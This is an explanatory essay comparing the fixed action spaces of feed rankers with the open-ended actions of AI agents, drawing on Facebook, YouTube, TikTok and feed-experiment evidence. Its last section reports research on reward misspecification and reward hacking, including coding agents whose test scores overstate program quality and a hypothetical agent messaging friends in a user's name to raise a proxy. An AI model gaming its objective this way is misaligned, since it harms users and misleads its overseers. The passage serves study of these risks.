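# Fixed action spaces of ranking systems and open-ended actions of AI agents: which owner controls carry over

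## How do the actions of a ranker differ from those of an agent?

A ranking system, or *ranker*, is a program that selects items from an existing collection and puts them in order. Social media feeds, search engines and the rows of suggested products in online shops are all rankers. Companies have run them for more than two decades. An AI *agent* is a newer kind of program built around a language model, a neural network that writes text. That text operates other software to run code, search the web, send messages and place orders.

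The *owner* of a ranker or an agent is the organisation that deploys it and has the job of controlling it. When a shop runs an agent on a model rented from an AI company, the shop is the owner and the AI company is the model's developer. A *lever* is any means by which the owner changes or limits what the system does, such as a list of banned topics or a trial on one per cent of users before everyone gets a new version.

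Owner controls act on the system's *action space*, the set of all actions it can take at a given moment. The term is common in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, and writers on agents have kept it. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (2023) uses it in this sense, while Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define it by the tools an agent has, its permissions, and the systems it can communicate with.

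Owners of rankers have long experience with their controls. How much that experience helps the owner of an agent depends on how much those controls rely on a ranker's particular action space.

### How a ranker fills a screen

Instagram's Explore page, for example, shows each user a grid of photos and videos chosen by a ranker. Hundreds of millions of people visit the page every day, according to Instagram's owner, Meta (2023), and the ranker must fill each grid immediately from billions of items. Scoring them all with a good model would take far too long, so the system narrows the pool in stages.

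Instagram Explore begins by gathering up to 1,500 candidate photos and videos, according to *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public description that Meta updated in June 2026. Some come from authors the user has engaged with, and others resemble media the user has engaged with. One method uses two neural networks, one that turns the user into a list of numbers and another that does the same for each post. Training moves a user's list close to the lists of posts that the user tends to like, so the system can find candidates by looking for the posts whose lists are nearest to the user's. Because the posts' lists do not depend on who is looking, Meta can compute them ahead of time.

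Next comes scoring. A light model cuts the 1,500 candidates to 100. A heavier one then estimates, for each of those 100, how likely the user is to react in various ways: to like the post, save it, follow its author, watch more than 95% of the video, or tap "Not Interested". These are many numbers per post, and sorting needs one. In 2023 Meta explained how the system gets there. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for welcome reactions such as clicks and likes, and subtracts the results for unwelcome ones, such as a request to see less of this kind of post. In symbols:

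score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ − w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the model's estimated probabilities of a click, a like and a "see less", and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their weights, which people at the company tune. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a click has weight 1, a like 2 and a "see less" 5. Post A has probabilities of 30%, 10% and 2%, so its score is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.40. Post B has 20%, 16% and 1%, so its score is 0.20 + 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.47, and it ranks above A. If the owner lowers the weight of a like to 0.5, A scores 0.25 and B 0.23, so A ranks first even though the posts and the user haven't changed.

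Ranking systems apply rules after they score items. Meta's engineers describe filtering out or demoting items that other models have marked as potentially harmful, then reordering the rest so that, for instance, two posts by the same author do not appear in a row. The newsletter writer codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, found comparable steps in the feed code that X, formerly Twitter, has published. That code lowers the score of each additional post by the same author and runs another filter after selecting the top posts.

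The items that remain fill the grid. A *slate* is the ordered list of items that a ranker shows at one time. The user's scrolls, likes and skips become training data, and Meta's engineers wrote that they could retrain the Explore models every hour. The next request starts the funnel again. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) explains that Instagram uses ranking outside Explore to decide which comments appear in the feed, which notifications are important and whom a user might want to tag.

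### How an agent works through a task

*The Future is Agentic* (Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) gives an example from shopping. A user asks for "a Mickey Mouse-themed birthday party", a request that no ranked list of products answers. The system asks about colours and diets, and learns that the food must be gluten-free. It looks for cakes, decorations and party favours, then checks that the items work together. When the user asks for a larger cake and some balloons, the system repeats the process.

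In each round, the language model receives one long text containing the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.

1. *Plan.* The model writes down what to do next, for instance to find cakes that suit the guests.
2. *Call a tool.* It writes a line in a set format, such as `search_cakes(theme="Mickey Mouse", diet="gluten-free")`. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads this line and runs the search.
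3. *Observe.* The harness adds the search results to the text.
4. *Repeat.* The model reads the longer text and writes the next step, until it writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

The model produces only text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. This is why the same model can be harmless in a chat window but have real effects in an office.

Maragheh and Deldjoo consider a system fully autonomous if it chooses its own next step while it runs. A program that always fetches product descriptions and then writes a recommendation from them is not fully autonomous, because engineers fixed the sequence beforehand. An autonomous agent can choose to search again, ask the user a question, consult a policy checker or stop.

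Suppose the shop that owns the party planner also gives it a payment card, an e-mail account and the ability to run code. It can then order the cake from a bakery, e-mail the guests' parents, and write a short script that compares delivery times. Nobody at the shop wrote those e-mails or that script, or could have listed them in advance.

### Why size is the wrong measure

It is tempting to put the difference down to numbers, with a ranker choosing among few options and an agent among many. The arithmetic does not bear this out. Take a ranker with 1,000 candidate posts and 10 positions to fill. There are 1,000 ways to fill the top position, 999 for the next, and so on down to 991, which makes

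1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 991 ≈ 9.6 × 10²⁹ slates.

An owner can check every part of every slate in a feed by checking each of 1,000 posts once, because all the slates consist of those posts. Inspecting the slates one by one would be impractical, since a computer that printed a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years to print them all.

When its behaviour is divided finely enough, an agent arguably also selects and orders items from an existing collection. Language models write one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the model's action space at each step as, by default, its entire vocabulary, which is a fixed list. If the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, for example, a 20-token command has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, a vast but finite number.

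An owner who approves every token in an agent's vocabulary still doesn't know what messages the agent will write. For example, an e-mail that confirms a cake order and one that cancels it share most of their words. Engineers can also block, at each step, the tokens that would break a required format. This ensures that a payment command has an amount and a recipient in the right places, but not that the amount is correct or that the recipient is the bakery.

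A post, by contrast, keeps most of its character wherever it appears, but the posts around it can matter. Ten posts about dieting may each be unobjectionable and still make a bad slate for a fourteen-year-old, and a check on single posts will miss that. Rules about the whole slate, like the one that separates posts by the same author, exist for this reason, and a program can apply them to the finished slate just before it appears.

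### Four properties of a ranker's actions

The owner of a feed ranker can list every post it could show, because the candidates sit in a database, each with an identifier. The list grows whenever someone posts, so it is fixed only at the moment of choice, but the ranker still cannot show a post that nobody has made. *DynaSaur* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2024) notes that many agents also choose from a set of actions that engineers wrote beforehand, but objects that such a set takes great effort to draw up and restricts what the agent can plan and do. It presents an agent that writes new actions for itself, as programs, in the middle of a task, so the set of possible actions is potentially infinite and nobody fixes it in advance. An owner who limits such an agent to a fixed set gives up some of the flexibility it was designed to have.

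A feed ranker's actions all have the form "show this item in this position", so one formula can score them all and any two scores are comparable. An agent planning a party can ask a question, run a search, send a message or pay a bill. In each case there is an answer to whether asking the user another question is better than paying now, but the task doesn't come with a common scale for comparing the two.

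The owner of a ranker can check each post before the ranker selects it. The post has often existed for hours or days by then, and in that time a classifier can score it, users can report it and a moderator can take it down. An agent's e-mail doesn't exist until the model writes it, and the harness may send it a moment later, so any check has to happen in between, on a text that nobody has seen. Often the text alone isn't enough to judge the e-mail. For example, "Please go ahead with the larger cake" is a bad mistake if the customer hasn't agreed to the price.

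**A ranker's choice of slate directly changes only the arrangement of pictures in the owner's app.** It also affects what people do after an hour of scrolling, which is what most complaints about feeds concern, but those effects pass through a person who looks at the screen and then acts. When an agent orders a cake, the order goes into the bakery's books with nobody in between.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers train agents by reward, makes a similar distinction in its formal definition of an agent. It divides the agent's action space into text, which people or programs read but which does not itself change the outside state, and actions proper, which fetch information or change that state. Drafting an e-mail therefore counts as text and sending it as an action, even though the words are the same.

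An agent may lack these properties, but some agents keep several of them. For example, an agent that can only read files and answer questions changes nothing outside its owner's systems. *Dyad* (2026) describes a design for agents that mix writing with decisions. At each step, the environment provides a set of permissible actions that can be listed, such as the teams that could receive a support request. A later section covers such mixed systems.

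### The contrast in formal terms

Let *C* be the set of candidates at a given moment, *n* of them, and let the slate have *k* positions. The ranker's action space is

A_ranker = { (i₁, …, i_k) : every i in *C*, no item twice }, with n! / (n − k)! members.

A slate of *k* items passes the owner's item check exactly when every item in it passes. The owner can check all *n* available items in advance and so determine which of the n!/(n − k)! possible ordered slates pass, apart from rules about the slate as a whole.

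For the agent, the most convenient definition comes from Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a survey of recommender systems built around agents, because it starts from the ranker and adds to it. At each turn *t* the system has a history of what the user has entered and what it has put out, together with an internal state that holds profiles and memory. From these it chooses an action a_t out of an action space A. In the classical system each action is "recommend item i", with i from a fixed catalogue. In the agentic system the authors add three groups: dialogue actions (ask, confirm, explain, negotiate a trade-off), tool actions (retrieve, filter, query a knowledge base, browse the web) and, where the deployment includes them, environment actions (add to cart, reserve, schedule). Written as a union:

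A_agent = A_recommend ∪ A_dialogue ∪ A_tool ∪ A_environment.

An agent's tools form a short list of kinds of action, not of individual actions. A single tool action is a pair (f, x), where f is the name of a tool and x is the input that the model writes for it. The owner can list the names, since someone had to connect each tool, but there can be too many possible inputs to list. For a tool that looks up the opening hours of one of twelve branches, x has twelve possible values. For "browse the web", x can be any web address, and for "run code", any program that fits. Combining actions makes the set larger still. Zhang and colleagues construct it recursively, so that one action may be a sequence of simpler ones. There is also, in general, no counterpart to c. An owner can know that the e-mail tool works, that the address belongs to a customer and that the text contains no forbidden word, and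 still not know whether this message should go to this customer today.

A *fixed action set* is an action space whose members the owner can list and check before the system chooses among them. The owner can check them one by one or, as with slates, check the parts from which a simple rule builds them all. An *open-ended action set* is an action space whose members the owner cannot list in advance, because the system composes them. A product's label is a poor guide to which kind of action set it has. Lin and colleagues stress that many systems called agentic recommenders still end by showing a ranked list.

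### Four levers

Owners have controlled rankers mainly in four ways.

- *Setting the objective.* The owner picks the quantity that the system is built to raise. In Explore this means the reactions that the models predict and the weights in the formula. Platforms change such weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an essay on the ranking code that Twitter made public.
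- *Ruling out actions.* The owner removes an item, or a whole class of items, so that no score can bring it back.
- *Testing and reviewing.* The owner tries a change on past data or on a small share of users before everyone gets it, and examines what the system has shown.
- *Undoing.* The owner restores last week's version, takes a post down or simply fills the screen again.

Each control depends on particular properties of the ranker's actions. A weighted sum is easy to write when every action is of one kind. A ban requires something that can be listed and checked. A test on past data is informative to the extent that future actions resemble those in the log, which is more likely when they come from a known collection. An action is easy to undo as long as its effect has not left the app.

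Owners of agents have controls with the same names as those for ranking systems. They can write instructions, withhold the payment tool, run the agent on trial tasks and restore a database from its backup. The owner of an agent that sorts support requests among five teams has nearly all the control that the owner of a feed has, but the owner of an agent that plans parties with a payment card and an e-mail account does not.

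## How have platform owners controlled their ranking systems?

Owners of social media platforms have used all four levers on their feeds, and part of the record is public. This *platform evidence* on how well owners control their rankers comes from company announcements, leaked internal documents and experiments by outside researchers. Outsiders can rarely check the figures in the announcements. The leaked documents record what staff measured and argued about in private, but whistleblowers and journalists chose which ones to release. The experiments have published methods, but several tested feeds that no platform has adopted.

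Adjusting a ranker can change what people see and how long they stay without changing what they think. Companies measure the first two all the time, but evidence on attitudes is scarcer, and nearly all of it comes from the experiments.

### Changing the weights

In 2017 people were posting less on Facebook and talking to each other less, and the company wanted to reverse this. Its news feed sorted posts by a single score, a weighted sum much like Instagram Explore's, so engineers could respond by raising the weights on signs of conversation. In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reconstructed the weights from internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. From 2017 an emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") counted as much as five likes, and a reply to a post counted as much as 30. Facebook had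 told the news site Mashable that reactions counted just "a little more than likes".

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", a measure that put heavy weight on comments, replies and reshares. Citing an internal note from December 2017, CNN Business reported that staff had built the first version in just over a month. The note raised the question of how anyone could use rigorous research to weight likes against comments in so little time. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant research had led to the measure, that the company had tested various versions before launch, and that the change was not a "sea change".

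Such weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 likes and 2 replies, while a post attacking a politician gets 20 likes, 15 angry reactions and 10 replies. If every response counted once, the photo would lead 102 to 45. With one point for a like, five for a reaction and 30 for a reply, the attack leads 395 to 160. Facebook's formula used predicted responses for each user instead of final counts, but the weights affect the order in the same way.

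Facebook wanted conversation among friends and family, but it had chosen ranking weights that favoured any strong response. Early on, a staff member wrote that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

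People outside the company also adapted to the change. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting on the leak, political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers that the change had forced them to "skew negative" in their posts. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official in 2018 that his staff felt pressure to make bad content because that was what now spread. The formula had no weight for party messaging or BuzzFeed's editorial choices. Both changed because people saw which posts did well and made more of them, so a test on existing posts before launch would have missed the effect.

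It is hard to say how much of the angrier feed came from the new weights. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab described data from the tracking company NewsWhip in which articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and the angry reaction dominated many pages. It added that such content might have risen without the ranking. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports a later comparison by outside researchers of posts by local parties in the United States. Total shares of local Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, even though the Democratic parties posted more often. The researchers thought the ranking might be responsible but found it difficult to be sure.

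Reason (2021) objected that the press coverage was unfair, because "love" had the same weight of five as "angry" and users clicked it about 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry". This fairly rebuts the idea that Facebook set out to promote anger. The weighting was still a fault, because the angry clicks were concentrated on the posts that Facebook's staff most wanted to limit. Although they were a small part of the total, they could still decide the rank of a particular piece of health misinformation.

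Merrill and Oremus traced the later cuts:

| Date | Value of an "angry" reaction, in likes | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

A proposal to value some reactions less than others had circulated since July 2019. One employee called it an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments. Managers dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because they did not want to treat some emotions as worth more than others. The weight of the anger reaction reached zero 14 months after the first proposal. According to the leaked documents, users then saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The company's data scientists made these measurements, and outsiders have not been able to repeat them. Still,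 staff had little reason to overstate the benefits of a change that their managers had resisted for more than a year.

YouTube has described a similar trade-off. Its recommendations had favoured videos that people clicked on, and engineers added watch time as a signal. YouTube says views immediately fell by 20%, but it kept the signal because it thought watch time better reflected what viewers valued. It later added viewer surveys, since some people stay up late watching videos they regret.

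### Demoting posts

A demotion lowers a post's score without removing the post. Facebook demoted posts that its models marked as probably harmful, often by halving their scores. That usually pushed a post far down the feed, because the average score was a few hundred. In 2019 a data scientist at the company found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Halving a billion still left a score more than a million times the average, so those posts stayed at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote in a document that Merrill and Oremus quote.

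Each of the two rules was reasonable on its own. High weights raised posts that drew a strong response, and halving scores lowered posts that looked harmful, but the posts with the most extreme scores were often harmful. The problem was worse for live video, because Facebook wanted more people to use it and let its weight go as high as 600 times. According to one internal document, this helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast.

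A demotion could also fail without any change to its rule. If a software fault kept a feed from applying its demotions for several months, more people would see the posts that the feed should have pushed down. An owner who checked only that the rule existed would miss the failure, so the owner also has to count how many people see those posts.

Demotions work on average. Merrill and Oremus report that when Facebook switched off its safety measures for a subset of users as a test, those users saw more misinformation, more low-quality posts and more "sexual/shocking" content. This is some of the cleaner evidence in the leak, because Facebook compared users who differed only in whether the measures were on.

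YouTube's demotion of *borderline* videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules without doing so, is the best-known case outside Facebook. Examples include videos claiming that the earth is flat. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer of these videos, and estimated that the change would affect less than 1% of the content on the site. It did not remove them, so people could still find them by searching or by subscribing to a channel.

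YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that the company classifies videos by having outside evaluators judge their quality using public guidelines. Each video receives up to nine opinions, and certified experts judge certain subjects. Doctors, for example, assess claims about medical treatments. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus, and the models review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

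By the end of 2019 YouTube had made more than 30 changes to its recommendations and claimed a 70% average drop in watch time of this content. The figure covers only US viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. It compares the four weeks from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the time in January when YouTube first acted. YouTube defined the category, trained the models that apply it and did the counting. If the models missed a new kind of conspiracy video, the figure would not include its watch time. YouTube later wrote that by March 2021 it had extended the changes to every market where it operates.

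Even so, a fall of that size in under a year is plausible for a ranking system. A recommended video reaches most of its viewers because the system shows it to them, and the owner can stop the system from doing so. The figure doesn't measure whether belief in a flat earth declined.

### Boosting posts by hand

Owners can also raise a chosen item in the ranking. Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (January 2023) reported that TikTok staff could pick a video and have the app show it to people until it reached a set number of views, which TikTok calls *heating*. Heated videos made up "around 1-2 percent" of all daily video views, according to a leaked internal manual, the MINT Heating Playbook, quoted by Futurism.

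TikTok gave a much smaller number. A spokesperson said that heated content made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, and that only a few people, based in the United States, could approve content for promotion there. TikTok's figure is a share of videos, while the earlier one is a share of views. If both are right and cover the same feeds, the average heated video drew between 500 and 1,000 times as many views as the average video. TikTok's figure may describe the United States alone, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much heating can boost a video.

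According to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*, which summarised the Forbes report, TikTok employees broke company policy by using heating to boost their own videos and those of their spouses. One video that staff heated for someone they knew personally passed three million views. The company also used heating to attract influencers and brands, since high view counts made a partnership with TikTok look worthwhile. Viewers could not tell heated videos from those the ranker had picked. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step".

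### Emergency settings

Before the November 2020 US presidential election, Facebook prepared temporary restrictions that staff called "break the glass" measures. NPR (2021) found in the Haugen documents that they included efforts to slow the growth of political groups. Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* also lists a freeze on comments under some group posts and a block on changing a group's name to include terms that cast doubt on the election result.

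Facebook scored publishers internally on "news ecosystem quality". Several days after the 2020 US election, while officials were still counting votes, it raised the weight of that score in the feed. Traffic rose for CNN, NPR and the New York Times, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Facebook confirmed in December that it had restored the earlier weight. In the same weeks, Twitter changed its interface to make it harder to repost without adding a comment. It measured a 20% fall in sharing, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook, Twitter Reverse Changes Meant to Curb Vote Misinformation*, and then restored the old button.

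By the time a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook was receiving about seven times as many hourly reports of posts inciting violence as in the week before. It hurried to restore measures it had withdrawn and, among other changes, capped the ranking weight on live video at 60, a tenth of the former maximum.

Accounts differ on how many of its protective measures Facebook had withdrawn. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), which carried an Associated Press report on the leaked papers, reported that it had withdrawn as many as 22. Facebook's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) says that the company kept "many" of them in place more than a month after news organisations had called the result. Both statements can be true, since "many" does not specify a number. A leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that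 investigated the attack gives the dates on which Facebook turned twelve of the measures on and off. One of the staff who wrote the memo said in Tech Policy Press (2024) that the committee had received the full list, but that the public still knew very little about the changes.

Facebook called it absurd to blame the attack on how it had handled one part of its election work, and the evidence can't settle the matter. The company turned on many measures at once during an election and kept no group of users on the ordinary feed for comparison, so nobody can separate the effect of the measures from the effect of the news. The episode shows that a large owner can change its ranker's behaviour within hours or days, but deciding when it was safe to change it back proved much harder.

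### Replacing the ranker

The most drastic control is to remove the ranker and show the newest posts first. Researchers from Meta and several universities tested this during the 2020 election by moving a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and comparing them over three months with users who kept the usual one (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

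People spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, perhaps because a feed without scores also has no demotions. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more from moderate friends. Yet their political knowledge and *affective polarization* (how much people like their own party's supporters and dislike the other side's) did not change significantly.

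In Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, Andrew Guess discusses two sister studies. One removed reshared posts and the other reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources, but neither changed attitudes. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, interpreted the results as showing the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization.

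All of those studies took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the ranked feed off and turning it on, without the platform's cooperation. X let each user choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three quarters had previously used the ranked feed, and the rest had used the chronological one.

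Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged and somewhat more conservative in their views on policy, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Users who moved the other way did not change. The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. Those follows stay in place when the ranker is turned off, so its influence persists. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

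This explanation fits the earlier result on Facebook, but people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that surveys don't record, and they may react more strongly to a change. The positive findings also rest on about 1,200 people. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by conventional standards, though they appeared after only seven weeks.

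### Changing what the feed favours

Other researchers kept the ranked feed and altered it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that intercepts a user's X feed, has a language model score it, and reorders it before the user sees it. This adds about three seconds when the feed first opens. The model looked for eight features in political posts, such as support for political violence and hostility to the other party, and flagged posts with at least four. For seven days in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

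*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. It compared the ordinary feeds with five alternatives. Two reordered posts by qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and moral outrage down the feed. A third replaced some political posts with posts that contradict party stereotypes, and a fourth replaced some with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets.

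The table compares the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 55th place.

| Experiment | Output and use | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram | Substantially less time; more political and untrustworthy content | No significant change |
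| Gauthier and colleagues: ranked feed turned on, X | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no change in polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranked feed turned off, X | No significant change in engagement | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts, X | Flagged posts down 91%; no significant change in use | 2.1 points warmer to the other party, on a scale of 100 |
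| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts, X | Flagged posts up 23%; no significant change in use | 2.5 points colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues: five alternatives together, three platforms | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 | Gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 points smaller |

In the clearest case, Piccardi and colleagues removed 90% of hostile posts and shifted users' feelings by about two points on a 100-point scale. Whoever controls a ranker has much less control over its users' attitudes than over its output. Small shifts still matter, because American partisans have grown further apart by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point shift undoes around two and a half years of that change.

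The reduction in polarization that Stray and colleagues found, 0.027 standard deviations, is also less certain than the size of their sample suggests. Polarization was one of ten preregistered outcomes, seven of which showed no significant effect. Only two of the five alternatives reduced it significantly on their own: the one that also pushed down insults and outrage, and the one that added news. On the other hand, all five were estimated to reduce polarization, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read their feeds on phones. An owner that made the same change for everyone might see a larger effect, since politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently. The 2018 weights also influenced what they wrote, but in the opposite direction.

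Piccardi and colleagues targeted one kind of post and found an effect, whereas the chronological feed had none. A chronological feed changes everything at once, and some of the changes may cancel out, such as fewer uncivil posts and more untrustworthy ones. Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that feelings about parties seldom shift within a few weeks, while opinions on a current event change more easily. Neither account explains the whole pattern. The studies covered different platforms in different years, and an owner can alter its ranker during an experiment without telling the researchers.

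Owners have an obvious reason to prefer their existing feeds if users would spend less time on the alternatives. The evidence on whether they would is mixed. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss in their preprint, while The Decoder, reporting on the published version, described slightly less time on the platform and fewer likes among people with cleaner feeds. Stray and colleagues measured small losses on Facebook and Reddit and a gain on X. They conclude that X's own ranking was not maximizing the time users spent there, at least on desktop computers. Participants with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The drop came mainly from the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes, possibly because both replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they had never chosen to follow.

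## Does setting the objective still steer a system that can do more?

Facebook's 2018 feed change used counts of comments and reactions as a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the owner wants, in this case conversation among friends. Agents have proxy objectives too. For example, a developer may train a coding model by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests, although customers want a program that works. Any proxy scores some actions wrongly, and the harm depends on whether the system can take those actions.

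### What a wrong score costs

Suppose a system must choose one action for a user of a social media app, and we know what each action is really worth to her. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Action | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Show post A | 5 | 4 |
| Show post B | 4 | 5 |
| Show post C | 3 | 2 |
| Message the user's friends in her name | 9 | −20 |

A ranker can only show posts. Of three posts, it picks post A, which has the highest proxy score and is worth 4. Post B is worth 5, so the loss is 1.

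Suppose the owner lets the system write and send messages as well. It could message the user's friends in her name and beg them to comment on her posts. Many of them would, so this action has a proxy score of 9. Its true value is −20, since she never wrote the messages and will have to explain them. The system picks this action, and the loss is 5 − (−20) = 25.

Nobody changed the proxy between the two cases, and its errors on the three posts are as small as before. To see where the extra loss comes from, let S be the proxy score, V the true value, c the action the system chooses and b the best action available. Then

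loss = V(b) − V(c) = [S(c) − V(c)] + [V(b) − S(b)] − [S(c) − S(b)]

The first bracket is how much the proxy overrates the chosen action, the second is how much it underrates the best action, and the third is the chosen action's lead in proxy score. With three posts, the loss is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. With the fourth action, it is 29 + 1 − 5 = 25, nearly all of it because the proxy overrates the messages. Always choosing the action with the highest proxy score tends to make the first bracket large, because a bad action can only come first if the proxy overrates it.

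The more actions a system considers, the more likely it is to encounter a harmful one that scores higher than any harmless one. If one action in 10,000 is of this kind, a system that considers ten random actions will encounter one about 0.1% of the time, while a system that considers 10,000 will encounter at least one about 63% of the time. The same applies to a feed with a larger pool of posts, but the feed's owner can check the pool.

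More options can also help. If the messages had been worth 20, the user would have been 16 points better off than with post A. Owners give agents more tools for this reason, and with a good enough proxy, every new tool would help.

The two systems also differ in how bad the worst case can be. A ranker limited to the three posts can do no worse than show post C, so the user can lose at most 3 however wrong its weights are, and an owner who finds that too much can remove post C. The worst eligible post in a real feed may be far more harmful, and a slate can be worse than the posts in it, but the owner can search for the worst posts and remove them. An agent's owner has no list of possible actions to search. Permissions, which are rules enforced outside the model on what an agent may use, cap some losses, since an agent without a payment card cannot spend money, but nobody knows in advance what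 the worst action within those limits is.

### An early controlled test

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when a system gets better at raising a flawed proxy. They open with the example of YouTube's ranker, whose emphasis on watch time they say harmed users' satisfaction. They then used trial and error to train small neural networks in four simulations, which involved controlling cars on a highway, setting a city's social distancing rules during the COVID pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

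The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks, along with the true objective each was meant to represent. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some replaced a quantity with a similar one, and one measured only part of the road. The researchers then made the networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the task. The true objective fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, but not in the other four. In one version of the Atari game, for example, larger networks flew the plane better and did well on both the proxy and the true objective.

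In four of the five bad cases, the true objective dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size and its behaviour changed. The researchers call this a *phase transition*. On the highway, for example, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and never let it merge. The cars on the highway far outnumbered it and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed went up. The average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck. The smaller networks' good behaviour did not indicate that this would happen.

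The researchers varied the action space only in the traffic simulation, where a controller sets a car's acceleration. They rounded the controller's choice to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. When they made the step smaller, so that the controller could choose more finely, the true objective fell while the proxy stayed roughly constant, so an owner who watched only the proxy would not have noticed the decline.

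This is the closest the study comes to comparing a ranker with an agent, but it is not a close comparison. A car with a finer accelerator can still only speed up and slow down. No controller gained a new kind of action, unlike the system in the invented example, which became able to send messages. The pandemic controller had only three actions (tighten the rules, loosen them or leave them alone), yet one of its proxies produced a sudden drop. A short list of actions is therefore weak protection when a system acts many times in a row, because the harm can come from the sequence.

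In most cases the proxy and the true objective were strongly and positively correlated, but the true objective could still fall as the networks grew. Owners often choose a metric because it has tracked user satisfaction in the past. That record comes from an earlier system, which may not have found the actions that raise the metric without raising satisfaction.

More recent work on language models suggests that stronger systems do not always do more damage. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it in coding agents by how much their validation scores overstate the quality of the programs they write. The gap grew with the size of the program, because the possible interactions between a program's parts multiply faster than the tests of its individual features. The gap was smaller, though not zero, for models that did better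 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

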